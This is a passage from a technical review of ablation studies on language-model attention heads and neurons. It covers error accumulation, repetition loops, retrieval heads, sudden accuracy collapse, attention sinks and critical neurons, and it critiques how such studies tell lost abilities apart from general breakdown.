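This formula has no threshold. As the error rate rises from 0.05% to 1.1%, the share of intact 200-step runs falls from 90% to 10%. For 20-step runs, the same drop occurs between about 0.5% and 11%. So an ablation that raises the error rate to 1% would do little harm to short answers but ruin most long ones, even though the heads contribute the same amount per step in both.

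Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln (1-e)}$$

For a success rate of one half, this gives 693 steps at an error rate of 0.1% and 69 steps at 1%.

The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the last assumption explicit by requiring that adding tokens to two texts never brings them closer together. This is true if we compare texts token by token, but not if we only care about the final answer, since a model can mistakenly write "1 hour 45 minutes" and then correct it.

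**Errors can make later errors more likely.** Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered directly, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an old mistake forward did not count as a new error. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

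*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for this kind of feedback. If each earlier error adds an amount $c$ to the error rate of every later step, and the rate in an error-free context is $\bar q$, the average rate at step $t$ is roughly

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1 + c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar q = 0.1\%$ and $c = 0.01$, the rate at step 200 would be about 0.7%. The paper presents this as a qualitative approximation and does not fit it to data. The feedback leaves the share of error-free runs at 82%, because the extra risk begins only after the first error, but it raises the average number of errors in the other 18%.

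**Steps are not equally risky.** *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only a few "key" tokens, perhaps 5% to 10% of a text, depend on distant context, and that the model's error rate on the rest approaches zero. If 18 of 200 tokens are key and only those carry a 1% risk of error, about 83% of runs finish without an error, compared with 13% if every token carries that risk. The paper combines other people's results, and nobody has yet measured the quantities in its argument together on one benchmark.

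### When the model can recover

Repetition loops come closest to meeting the no-recovery assumption. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) induced them in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, with greedy decoding and a 2,500-token limit. They prompted the models either to produce strictly formatted data from long, noisy texts or to draft, correct and expand an answer repeatedly. With the full cache, 93.5% to 100% of runs ended in a loop. Vocabulary variety stayed high for a while, then dropped sharply and remained low.

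Xu and colleagues attribute sudden failures to feedback through attention. Some heads' attention becomes fixed on the repeated phrase at the end of the text, and the model writes the phrase again. The new copy adds nearly identical keys and values to the cache, which keep those heads attending to the repetition.

Their remedy, LoopGuard, monitors the last 256 tokens. If the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache, along with much of the older context, and lets the model continue. This cut the loop rate to between 1.3% and 2.7%. Part of that drop could be an artefact, because a run counted as a loop only if it reached almost 2,500 tokens, and the treated runs stopped at around 1,400. But the text did become more varied, as the number of distinct tokens per answer rose from roughly 215 to 700 for Qwen on the data prompts. The models could still write once the repeated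 text was deleted, but they usually needed several deletions per answer.

The timing is also inconsistent with a constant error rate, which would make first failures most common at the beginning. LoopGuard intervened mostly between tokens 800 and 1,300 and almost never in the first 400. Because it often intervened several times in one answer, these figures are only a rough guide to when loops began. Xu and colleagues wrote the prompts to cause loops in small models, so the rates don't apply to ordinary text.

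Models are much better at recovering from a damaged prompt. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small attention-only models on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and replaced some of the numbers at test time. The larger model, with 10 layers, had trained only on clean sequences, but it predicted the next number correctly about half the time with 40% of the sequence corrupted. After further training on half-corrupted sequences, it tolerated 90% corruption. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters also answered many questions correctly after Garg and Beck deleted, replaced or misspelled words.

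To trace the recovery, they copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, this had about 20 times as much effect at corrupted positions as at clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, the effect was larger at clean positions, and near the end almost all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction.

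The recovery did not seem to depend on a particular group of heads within a layer. Garg and Beck made attention uniform in 4, 6 or all 8 heads of a layer, and accuracy stayed close to its usual level. They averaged accuracy over layers, so one layer could still matter a lot.

Their results also complicate the idea that scores shift smoothly. They moved the model's internal state step by step from its clean value to its corrupted one, and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with a straight-line prediction. A quarter of the way to the corrupted value, the change in the pretrained models departed from the prediction about twice as much for inputs that ended in failure as for inputs that recovered. At the full distance, it departed about four times as much. So near a failure, doubling a disturbance may much more than double its effect.

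Whether a model can recover probably depends on what its context still contains. A number sequence with gaps still determines the next number, but a loop displaces the text that the model would need to recover. A long derivation falls between these cases because the problem statement is intact, but a wrong intermediate result may be the only version of that number in the context. Garg and Beck corrupted prompts rather than the model's own reasoning, so their results don't settle this case.

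### When too many heads are gone

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) found one of the clearest collapses as ablation increased. They studied StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters and 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads, respectively. The models had to fill in a missing piece of a Java program, such as a text string or the end of a line.

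Katzy and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the heads' attention patterns whether a completion would be correct. They then ranked the heads by SHAP value, a standard measure of how much each input contributes to a classifier's prediction, and zeroed between 1 and 800 heads. Each condition used 1,000 completions that the intact model got right and 1,000 that it got wrong.

Removing a few heads with extreme values, positive or negative, helped. At best, the 15-billion-parameter model gained 271 correct answers on line endings, net of those it lost. Removing more heads made performance collapse:

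| Model and task | Collapse, most positive heads first | Collapse, most negative heads first |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, text strings | 200 heads | 100 heads |
| 3B, line endings | 400 heads | 200 heads |
| 7B, text strings | about 200 heads | about 200 heads |
| 7B, line endings | about 400 heads | about 400 heads |

After the collapse, every answer was wrong, including those that had been right before. Removing random heads, or heads with values near zero, produced a gradual decline instead.

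The initial gain is less impressive than it looks, because half the sample consisted of the intact model's mistakes. Suppose an ablation corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones. In the balanced sample of 2,000 answers, that is a net gain of 270 correct answers. If the model were normally right 95% of the time, the same ablation would result in 27 fewer correct answers out of 2,000.

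Katzy and colleagues suggest that the model contains several circuits, or groups of cooperating components, that can each do the task. Removing a few heads would end a competition between circuits and so improve the answers, while removing more would eventually cut the last working circuit and cause the collapse. They say this explanation needs more research. Errors that accumulate over a text can't be the cause, because the study scored only one predicted token.

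Accuracy can collapse suddenly even if each removed head lowers the correct token's logit by the same small amount. Suppose ten heads each add 0.3 to that logit, and a rival token would lead by 1.0 without them. With all ten heads intact, the correct token leads by 2.0. It still leads by 0.2 with six heads removed, but trails by 0.1 with seven removed, so the answer changes even though the other three heads work exactly as before. If most prompts have similar leads, their answers will change at about the same number of heads removed, and accuracy will collapse.

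The complete collapse is also evidence against the loss of a single circuit. Some tasks had very few sensible answers, such as "true" or "false", so a model that had lost only the ability to choose between them should still guess right some of the time. Getting every answer wrong suggests that the model was no longer producing sensible candidates at all. Ablating the heads chosen for one task and testing the model on the others would help to distinguish these explanations, because removing a circuit specific to line endings should leave performance on text strings mostly intact.

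### The accuracy cliff in mathematical reasoning

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found a similar sudden failure in models that write out solutions to GSM8K problems. Pruning permanently removes parts of a model. In this paper, it zeroes a head's weights, so it acts like a zero ablation during both prefill and decode.

Mishra tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and two ordinary Qwen models of the same sizes. He scored each head by how much mean ablation lowered the log-probability of a chosen set of tokens, then pruned the lowest-scoring heads first. Accuracy stayed near its original level at first, then fell steeply.

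| Model | Heads | Intact accuracy | Heads pruned when accuracy has halved | Points lost by ranking heads on answer tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 336 | 62.7% | 40 (11.9%) | 27.6 (18.8 to 37.3) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 336 | 70.7% | 44 (13.1%) | 32.2 (26.4 to 38.6) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 784 | 65.3% | 118 (15.1%) | −1.1 (−18.6 to 21.2) |
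| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 784 | 93.3% | 118 (15.1%) | 20.5 (−7.4 to 38.4) |

The half-accuracy points come from 150 problems and a single ranking per model. In the smaller models, the first sweep skipped the steep part of the accuracy curve, but removing one head at a time showed a slope there. At least some of the apparent suddenness therefore came from the step size.

The order of removal also contributes to the sudden drop. If the least important heads are removed first, accuracy should hold steady at first and then fall. When Mishra instead ranked the heads of the smaller DeepSeek model by the size of their weights, accuracy fell to 1.2% after 40 heads were removed, whereas removing 40 heads by the better ranking left half the accuracy. Mishra also scored the heads by mean ablation but pruned them to zero, so a head that matters only for its constant output would get a low score and be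 removed early. The sudden drop could have come when pruning reached such heads.

**Answer-token scores miss the damage.** Scoring heads by their effect on the final answer distinguishes poorly between most of them. A written solution usually states the answer before the model repeats it in the required format, so the model only has to copy it, and removing most heads hardly affects that. With the reasoning in the context, the models gave the answer tokens a probability of about 99.6% to 99.99%, which Mishra calls saturation. In the two DeepSeek models, a single head accounted for at least 96% of the total answer-token score, and the order of the others was close to arbitrary.

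When pruned by this ranking, the two smaller models scored about 30 points lower than when pruned at the same dose by a ranking based on the reasoning tokens. The gap appeared in all five repetitions, each with different calibration data. Only 56% to 64% of their answers were in a usable format, compared with over 97% under the reasoning-token ranking. The larger models had only three repetitions, and their results varied too much to support a conclusion.

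Saturation may not be the whole reason. Mishra also scored the answer tokens with the reasoning removed from the context, which makes them much harder to predict. Pruning by those scores was just as bad, with drops of 27.6 and 35.9 points in the smaller models. Both rankings are flawed because they ignore the reasoning tokens. In an ablation study, the same mistake would make a failure look more sudden than it is, because the answer's score after an intact, fixed solution would stay flat at doses where the model could no longer write that solution itself.

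**Perplexity and accuracy can disagree.** In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the answer-token ranking gave worse accuracy but a slightly better negative log-likelihood on the reasoning text (lower by 0.35). Mishra concludes that perplexity can understate or misrank damage to reasoning. The conclusion is sound, but this evidence for it is weak. The accuracy difference in that model could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$), and in the larger DeepSeek model both measures slightly favoured the same ranking. In the smaller DeepSeek model, the negative log-likelihood rose sharply, by 3.18, as accuracy collapsed. If that is an average per token, perplexity was 24 times as high.

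The effects of single removals also poorly predict what happens when many components are removed together. Mishra ablated 50 groups of 100 MLP neurons in the smaller DeepSeek model. Removing a whole group usually made the reasoning text less predictable, but the neurons' individual effects added up to an increase in predictability in every group. The individual effects were too small for Mishra to measure reliably, so this result doesn't prove that neurons compensate for one another. He did not run the same comparison for heads.

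Mishra interprets the cliff as a loss of reasoning because the format usually stayed intact under the better ranking. The pruned heads may not have been dedicated to reasoning, however. When he subtracted each head's effect on other text to isolate "reasoning-specific" importance, the new ranking differed from the plain one no more than two versions of the new ranking, each computed from half the data, differed from each other.

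### One head that cost almost everything

In an appendix, Mishra reports ablating only the dominant head from the answer-token ranking. On 500 problems, accuracy fell from 60.4% to 2.6% in the smaller DeepSeek model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the larger one. Taken alone, these results seem to show that all mathematical reasoning depends on that head.

He also ablated three random heads from early layers in each model. In the smaller model, each ablation changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In the larger model, ablating one head lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, ablating another raised it by 1.8, and ablating the third lowered it by 45.4.

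Mishra rightly draws no conclusion from the probe. Ablating one of the three randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy by 45 points, so large losses may be common among early heads, and the dominant head may not be special. Three heads are too few to show how common such losses are, because one in three is statistically compatible with a true share from about 1% to 91%. He also had not checked whether the model reasoned badly or had stopped producing readable answers, either of which would bring accuracy close to zero. He proposes comparing the dominant head with 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers, and reporting the format rate alongside accuracy.

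He had planned to test a related idea, that pruning by answer tokens does more harm in models where one head dominates the ranking. Across the four models, it did less harm, if anything, where one head dominated more. But the two models with the most concentrated rankings were both DeepSeek models, and one of them was large and tested only three times, so he leaves the question open.

### Plots that separate the causes

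Researchers can choose one position in a fixed text and plot how far the original token's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring alternative as they strengthen the ablation. Multiplying a head's output by 0.9, then 0.8, and so on down to 0 allows smaller steps than removing whole heads. If the score difference shrinks steadily and the text changes when it crosses zero, greedy decoding explains the sudden change. A sudden drop in the difference itself would mean that something inside the model has changed abruptly.

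A survival plot shows the share of runs that have not yet failed at each step, for a fixed set of removed heads. A constant error rate gives a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis. In the rounding experiment by Khan and Kumar R, 32% of texts had changed by token 64 when the model verified four guessed tokens per pass. A constant rate of about 0.6% per token would bring that to 54% by token 128. The actual figure was 60%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 67.5%, so the data are consistent with a constant rate. Loops like those in LoopGuard would give a curve that stays flat for hundreds of tokens and then falls. In an ablation study, the plot should record derailments and not just changed words, and it should include a second curve for the intact model.

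When the model writes long answers, a cliff in the plot of accuracy against dose could mean either that errors accumulate or that the model needs a minimum number of heads. Over 200 steps, an extra error rate of only 0.35% per step would halve the share of intact runs, so Mishra's cliff could reflect a smooth rise in errors. Repeating the sweep on problems of different lengths would help to separate the two explanations. If errors accumulate, longer problems should fail at lower doses, but if the model needs a minimum number of heads, the cliff should stay at about the same dose, even for one-token answers.

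It also helps to plot a separate curve for each order of removal before averaging. Suppose a model has 784 heads and cannot work without one particular head. If researchers remove heads at random, each run collapses as soon as they remove that head, but the average over many runs falls in a straight line from the first removal to the last. The gradual decline that Katzy and colleagues saw when removing random heads might also be an average of sudden collapses that happened after different numbers of removals.

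## Loss of one ability or general breakdown

If an ablation makes a model fail at school mathematics, the model may have lost something required for mathematics, such as access to the numbers in the problem, or something required for any fluent output, such as the ability to continue a sentence sensibly. The second case is general breakdown. An effect is specific if it damages one task but spares others of similar difficulty and length.

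A low score on a mathematics test doesn't show whether a model has lost one ability or broken down generally, because a wrong sum and a page of repeated words both count as zero. Mishra therefore drew no conclusion from the finding that removing a single head almost eliminated correct answers on GSM8K. Researchers have to compare the model's performance on other tasks, and a poor choice of tasks can make general damage look specific.

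Small errors accumulate over a long text, so an ablation that does equal damage at every step can ruin a long task and barely affect a short one. The model then appears to have lost the ability that the long task tests. Differences in difficulty between tasks cause a similar problem. A small shift in the logits changes only close decisions, and a task on which the intact model already guesses has no accuracy to lose.

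### Finding a fact in a long text

Retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from a long context into the output, are a well-studied example of heads whose ablation may impair one specific ability. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for them with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid one sentence (the needle) in an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked a question that only this sentence answers. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco.

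A head gets credit for a token of the answer if its largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine of ten needle tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, and only 3% to 6% of heads had an average above 0.1.

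They then masked the highest-scoring heads on new needles. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads did much less harm.

The wrong answers are at least as informative as the scores. After the strongest heads were masked, the model gave incomplete answers, for example mentioning the sandwich but not the park. As more heads were masked, it increasingly invented answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues also saw the model copy an irrelevant passage, even without masking, when the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text.

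When the model recommends visiting the Golden Gate Bridge, it has lost the fact but can still write fluently and answer the question. This is good evidence against general breakdown.

The results on reasoning are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on three benchmarks, including GSM8K, both with written reasoning and with the answer alone. Masking retrieval heads clearly lowered the scores with written reasoning but hardly affected the answer-only scores. They argue that a model has to keep retrieving information from the question while it reasons, and in typical errors the model did fail to use information in the question. But written reasoning is also much longer, so small errors have more chances to accumulate. And if a model solves few GSM8K problems without written reasoning, its answer-only score cannot fall far. Masking random heads during the same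 written reasoning controls for length, as long as this does about as much damage on other tasks as masking retrieval heads.

### Inducing hallucinations on purpose

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, turned this failure into a method for making models more accurate. They run a model twice at each step, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked, and favour tokens that the intact model finds more likely than the masked one does:

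$$p(y) \propto \exp\big[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{base}}(y) - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}(y)\big]$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. In one version, $\alpha$ equals the entropy of the intact model's predictions, so the contrast is stronger when the model is less certain.

Suppose a document contains one answer to a question, but the model learned a different one in training. The intact model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the document's answer and 0.4 to the learned one, while the masked model assigns them 0.1 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 1$, their weights are $0.5^2/0.1 = 2.5$ and $0.4^2/0.7 \approx 0.23$, so the document's answer becomes about eleven times as likely as the learned one.

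NQ-Swap tests this kind of conflict by replacing the correct answer in a document with another name. In one example, the intact Llama3-8b-Instruct gave the name in the altered document, but it answered incorrectly after Gema and colleagues masked ten retrieval heads. Over the whole test, the entropy-based contrast raised the intact model's accuracy from 60.6% to 66.1%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 76.1% to 79.8%.

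These gains are indirect evidence that the masked model is not simply broken. If masking made every token equally likely, subtracting the masked model's predictions would leave the intact model's ranking unchanged, and greedy decoding would produce the same text. The answers can improve only if the masked model's predictions differ from the intact model's in a useful way, probably because the masked model relies less on the document. The evidence would be more specific to retrieval heads if masking them improved answers more than masking random heads.

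Masking probably removes only part of the model's access to the document. An alternative method, which contrasts the model with a copy that isn't given the document, reached 74.2% on NQ-Swap with the smaller model. The contrast also slightly lowered accuracy on a test of following instructions, from 70.2% to 68.4% in the smaller model.

### When the answer is not a copy

The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues counts only literal copying. Suppose a text mentions that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character has been to Paris. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and add information that favours the answer "Yuki". This would not raise the head's score, because the attended token is not the token the model generates.

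Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, proposed a score called LOCOS that measures what a head writes. For a source position $j$ and the correct answer token $y$, it is based on

$$\phi_j = a_{ij}\,(v_j W_O^h) \cdot u_y$$

where $u_y$ is the unembedding vector for $y$. The value $\phi_j$ is approximately what the head adds to the answer's logit, directly, from position $j$. With $n$ tokens in the needle and $N$ in the whole context, the score at one step is

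$$S_h = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j - \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

The fraction scales the contribution from the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. In the paper's example, the 12 needle tokens contribute 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Multiplying 58.3 by 12/2,988 gives 0.23, so the head scores about 4.5. A head that contributes equally to the answer from every position scores zero.

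They tested the ranking on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions avoid the wording of the needle. They scored outputs with ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences in the output and the correct answer. In 800 trials with Qwen3-8B, the intact model scored 0.401. Ablating the five heads with the highest LOCOS scores lowered this to 0.321, and ablating the top 50 lowered it to 0.000. Ablating 50 heads chosen by literal copying lowered it to 0.292. Ablating random heads gave scores between 0.358 and 0.402 across all the numbers of heads tested.

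With the same heads ablated, the models could still name the country of a given city, answer popular trivia questions and do simple sums at close to their usual accuracy. Gema and colleagues combine the two results in a dissociation score:

$$DS = \frac{R_0 - R}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P}{P_0}$$

Here $R$ is the retrieval score, $P$ is the average accuracy on the control tasks, and the subscript 0 marks the intact model. A score of 1 means complete loss of retrieval with no harm to the controls. In all six models, LOCOS reached the highest peak score of the methods tested.

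A high dissociation score is convincing only if the tasks match. An ablation that raised the error rate from 0.1% to 1% at every step of both tasks would score about 0.79 if $R$ came from a 200-step task and $P$ from a five-step one. Output length is less of a concern here, because NoLiMa answers are typically two to five tokens long and the controls also need only short answers. But NoLiMa contexts run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, while the controls are single questions. The ablation might harm anything the model does after a long text, including recall from memory. Putting the trivia questions after the same long texts would test this.

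The ablation method makes this control more important. Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with its average over 50 trials, rather than removing the head's output. This makes the head's attention roughly uniform, so it blends thousands of tokens on NoLiMa but perhaps only ten in a control question. Doing the same to random heads caused little damage, so the blending is not harmful in general, but it could do more damage in heads that write strongly towards possible answers.

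A score of exactly 0.000 also does not show how the model failed, because a fluent answer with the wrong name and an empty answer would both score zero. The intact performance on short questions is evidence against general breakdown, but examples of the failed answers would show whether the model was still fluent in long contexts.

Evidence from two other benchmarks suggests that the result extends beyond this one. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the same 50 heads cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects as they move. The pattern was weaker in other model families. Ablating LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. It also harmed literal retrieval in five of the six models, so these heads are not used only for answers that require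 interpretation.

### Five heads for arithmetic

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found similarly concentrated effects for mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming. Testing every head alone takes 1,024 runs in Llama-3.1-8B, and choosing five heads one after another takes 5,120. They used as few as 100 by zeroing many heads at once and fitting

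$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

The vector $y$ holds the accuracy in each run, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if run $i$ ablates head $j$ and 0 otherwise. The unknown $x_j$ is the effect of ablating head $j$, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, and $\varepsilon$ covers noise and interactions between heads. With more heads than runs, many values of $x$ fit the data. Bair and colleagues use the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the effects and so favours solutions in which most heads have no effect.

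For GSM8K, each of the 100 runs ablated 2% of the heads, about 20, so each head was ablated in only about two runs. Repeated searches therefore returned different sets of heads. On average, this method's top five included only a third of the top five heads found by testing every head alone.

Zeroing the five selected heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 40.6 points and the average on four general benchmarks by 1.0 point. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.99 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.82. A random set could easily produce a 10-point drop, but a 40-point drop is far outside that spread. Mean ablation of the selected heads lowered accuracy by a similar 36.3 points, so most of the damage came from losing the part of the heads' output that varies with the problem.

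All four general benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write a long solution. Comparing them therefore doesn't show whether the ablation damaged the model's mathematical ability or its ability to write long answers. A second test, Arithmetic, provides better evidence. Scores on it fell by 60.2 points, although Bair and colleagues had not used it to choose the heads. They also scored this test by comparing the likelihood of fixed answers, so difficulty writing long answers cannot explain the drop.

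Earlier work on the mechanism also supports a specific effect. Two of the five heads accounted for most of the damage, causing a 35% drop on GSM8K by themselves. Nikankin and colleagues had found that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Bair and colleagues identified the same two heads without looking at attention.

The evidence that ablation removes only one ability is weaker for some other models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, ablating the five mathematics heads lowered scores by 60.5 points on GSM8K and by 1.0 on the general benchmarks. However, four of the five are in the first two layers, where heads whose ablation damages many different tasks also tend to occur.

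### Heads that many tasks need

Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and removed them from the task-specific sets. The small effect of the remaining heads on general benchmarks is therefore partly a result of this filtering. The universal heads also show how easily a single control can mislead. The table gives changes in accuracy, in points, for Llama-3.1-8B, counting layers and heads from 0:

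| Heads zeroed | GSM8K | Arithmetic | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics heads | −40.6 | −60.2 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Five random heads | −6.0 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| Layer 1, head 31 | −77.2 | −85.3 | −47.8 | −32.8 | −0.2 |
| Layer 1, head 29 | −77.3 | −85.3 | −49.3 | −32.4 | −44.8 |

Results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, show that head 31 is not a mathematics head. A researcher who tested it on only GSM8K and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, would conclude that it is. Averaging several controls does not always distinguish a universal head from specialised ones either. In Qwen-2.5-14B, zeroing one universal head lowered scores by 44.5 points on programming and 19.7 on mathematics, but lowered the general average by only 1.9. Zeroing the five programming heads lowered the score on one programming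 benchmark by 36.0 points and the general average by 2.2.

With head 29 of layer 1 zeroed, Llama often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K. On one programming benchmark it answered every question with the same function, which tests whether a number is prime, and on another it wrote strings of backticks. On multiple-choice questions it gave all the options extremely low likelihoods. These failures look like general breakdown. The scores for swearing and rhyming hardly changed, but those tasks count suitable words, so a model can do well on them without writing a coherent paragraph.

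Ablating a head can impair performance on a question format rather than a subject. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing head 14 of layer 0 lowered MMLU accuracy from 60.4% to 23.7%, which is about chance. It also brought scores on three tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity close to chance, but changed the GSM8K score by only 1.3 points. If only the biology test had been run, the head would have seemed specific to hazardous biology. Bair and colleagues suggest instead that the model uses it to answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge. Scores on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, did not fall, so how a test presents and scores its options may also matter.

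### Why models need the first token

A model can also break down when researchers remove something that seems to contain no useful information, such as the first token, which is the usual attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes how Xiao and colleagues discovered the first token's importance. To save memory on long texts, they kept only the most recent tokens in the KV cache. This worked until the first few tokens dropped out, when perplexity rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens in the cache brought it back down.

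Those tokens often carry almost no meaning, so losing their content is an unlikely explanation. A better one is that a head's weights have to add up to 1 even when it finds nothing relevant. Write $a_s$ for the weight on the sink and $v_s$ for its value. Before the output projection, the head produces

$$a_s v_s + \sum_{j \ne s} a_j v_j$$

If researchers drop the sink from the cache, the softmax redistributes its weight over the remaining tokens in proportion to their existing weights:

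$$\frac{1}{1 - a_s} \sum_{j \ne s} a_j v_j$$

Suppose the sink receives 90% of the attention and its value is close to zero. The head normally writes very little to the residual stream, because the other tokens share only 10% of the weight. Without the sink, it writes ten times as much. The added output is a mixture of irrelevant words, and many heads add it at once.

If researchers instead keep the sink and set its value to zero, the head loses only $a_s v_s$, which was already close to zero. The other weights stay the same, so the output barely changes. On this account, the head needs the sink to absorb attention but does not need the sink's value.

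Rizwan and colleagues report measurements by Qiu and colleagues in which a 15-billion-parameter model placed 46.7% of its attention on the first token, averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer. For a head that placed 46.7% of its attention on the first token, losing that sink would multiply the contribution of the other tokens by 1.9. For a head that placed 83% there, it would multiply their contribution by 5.9.

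Another account holds that the model stores information at the first position for later layers to use. Both accounts predict heavy attention to the first token, so measuring the attention cannot distinguish them. Zeroing the values at that position is a better test, because it should do little harm if the sink only absorbs spare attention and considerable harm if later layers depend on stored information.

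Results from a different model design support the resting-place account. Qiu and colleagues trained models in which a gate, computed from the input, can shrink each head's output. A head can then write nothing without using a sink, and attention to the first token fell to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce this in models of about one million parameters, though models that small may behave differently from large ones.

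### Massive activations

Sinks tend to occur together with massive activations, a few coordinates of the residual stream that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. Normalisation may explain the connection. Suppose the stream at the first token is $(1000, 1, 1)$ in one text and $(1000, -2, 3)$ in another. Dividing each vector by its length gives almost exactly $(1, 0, 0)$ in both cases. Later heads would therefore compute nearly the same key from this position in any text, which gives them a fixed target for attention.

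If researchers set the large coordinate to zero, the vectors become $(0, 1, 1)$ and $(0, -2, 3)$, which point in quite different directions after normalisation. The key would no longer be constant, so heads that relied on it should lose their sink. This ablation should cause the same kind of breakdown as dropping the first tokens from the cache. Replacing the coordinate with its average should do little damage, because the average would preserve the sink.

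This reasoning applies to a model trained with massive activations, but sinks do not always require them. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, the largest activation averaged about 1,053 in the ordinary model and about 94 in the gated model. A simpler gate, shared by all the heads in a layer, also reduced the activations but left 30.1% of attention on the first token. Researchers who ablate massive activations should therefore measure attention to the first token afterwards rather than assume the sink has gone.

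### A few neurons that disable a model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* that zeroing very few neurons can also cause general breakdown. A neuron here is a single number in the output of one of the model's components. They added noise to a 30-token text, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in that order until perplexity on the text had risen at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 neurons.

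Most of these neurons were in the MLP's down projection, the matrix that writes the feed-forward network's output into the residual stream. Zeroing five of them in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.9 to 1.48 million. The effect was much smaller in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where zeroing 45 raised perplexity from 7.4 to 101.

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, zeroing all four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to about 1.6 million. Zeroing any three left it below 25, and zeroing any one left it below 18.5, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed all of them.

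The benchmark results point to general breakdown rather than lost knowledge. Three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored exactly zero on all seven benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A model that had lost its scientific knowledge but could still choose an option would get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing.

Qin and colleagues did less harm when they zeroed the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in the MLP's up and gate projections, which come before the down projection. Perplexity rose from 18.2 to 43.1 in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and from 13.5 to 498 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They call the damage mild, which is reasonable for Qwen, but Llama's 37-fold increase would be hard to call mild in a model meant to write text.

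The critical neurons may owe some of their importance to massive activations. They write directly into single coordinates of the residual stream, and they are ranked by the absolute size of the change, which favours neurons with large activations. Qin and colleagues argue that the neurons are not outliers in scale because the results were the same in 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision, but this shows only that rounding did not cause the collapse. Ranking neurons by activation size did not find the critical set, which is better evidence against a role for massive activations. However, averaging over many tokens could hide a coordinate that is huge only at the first token. Measuring attention to the first token before and after the ablation would be a more direct test.

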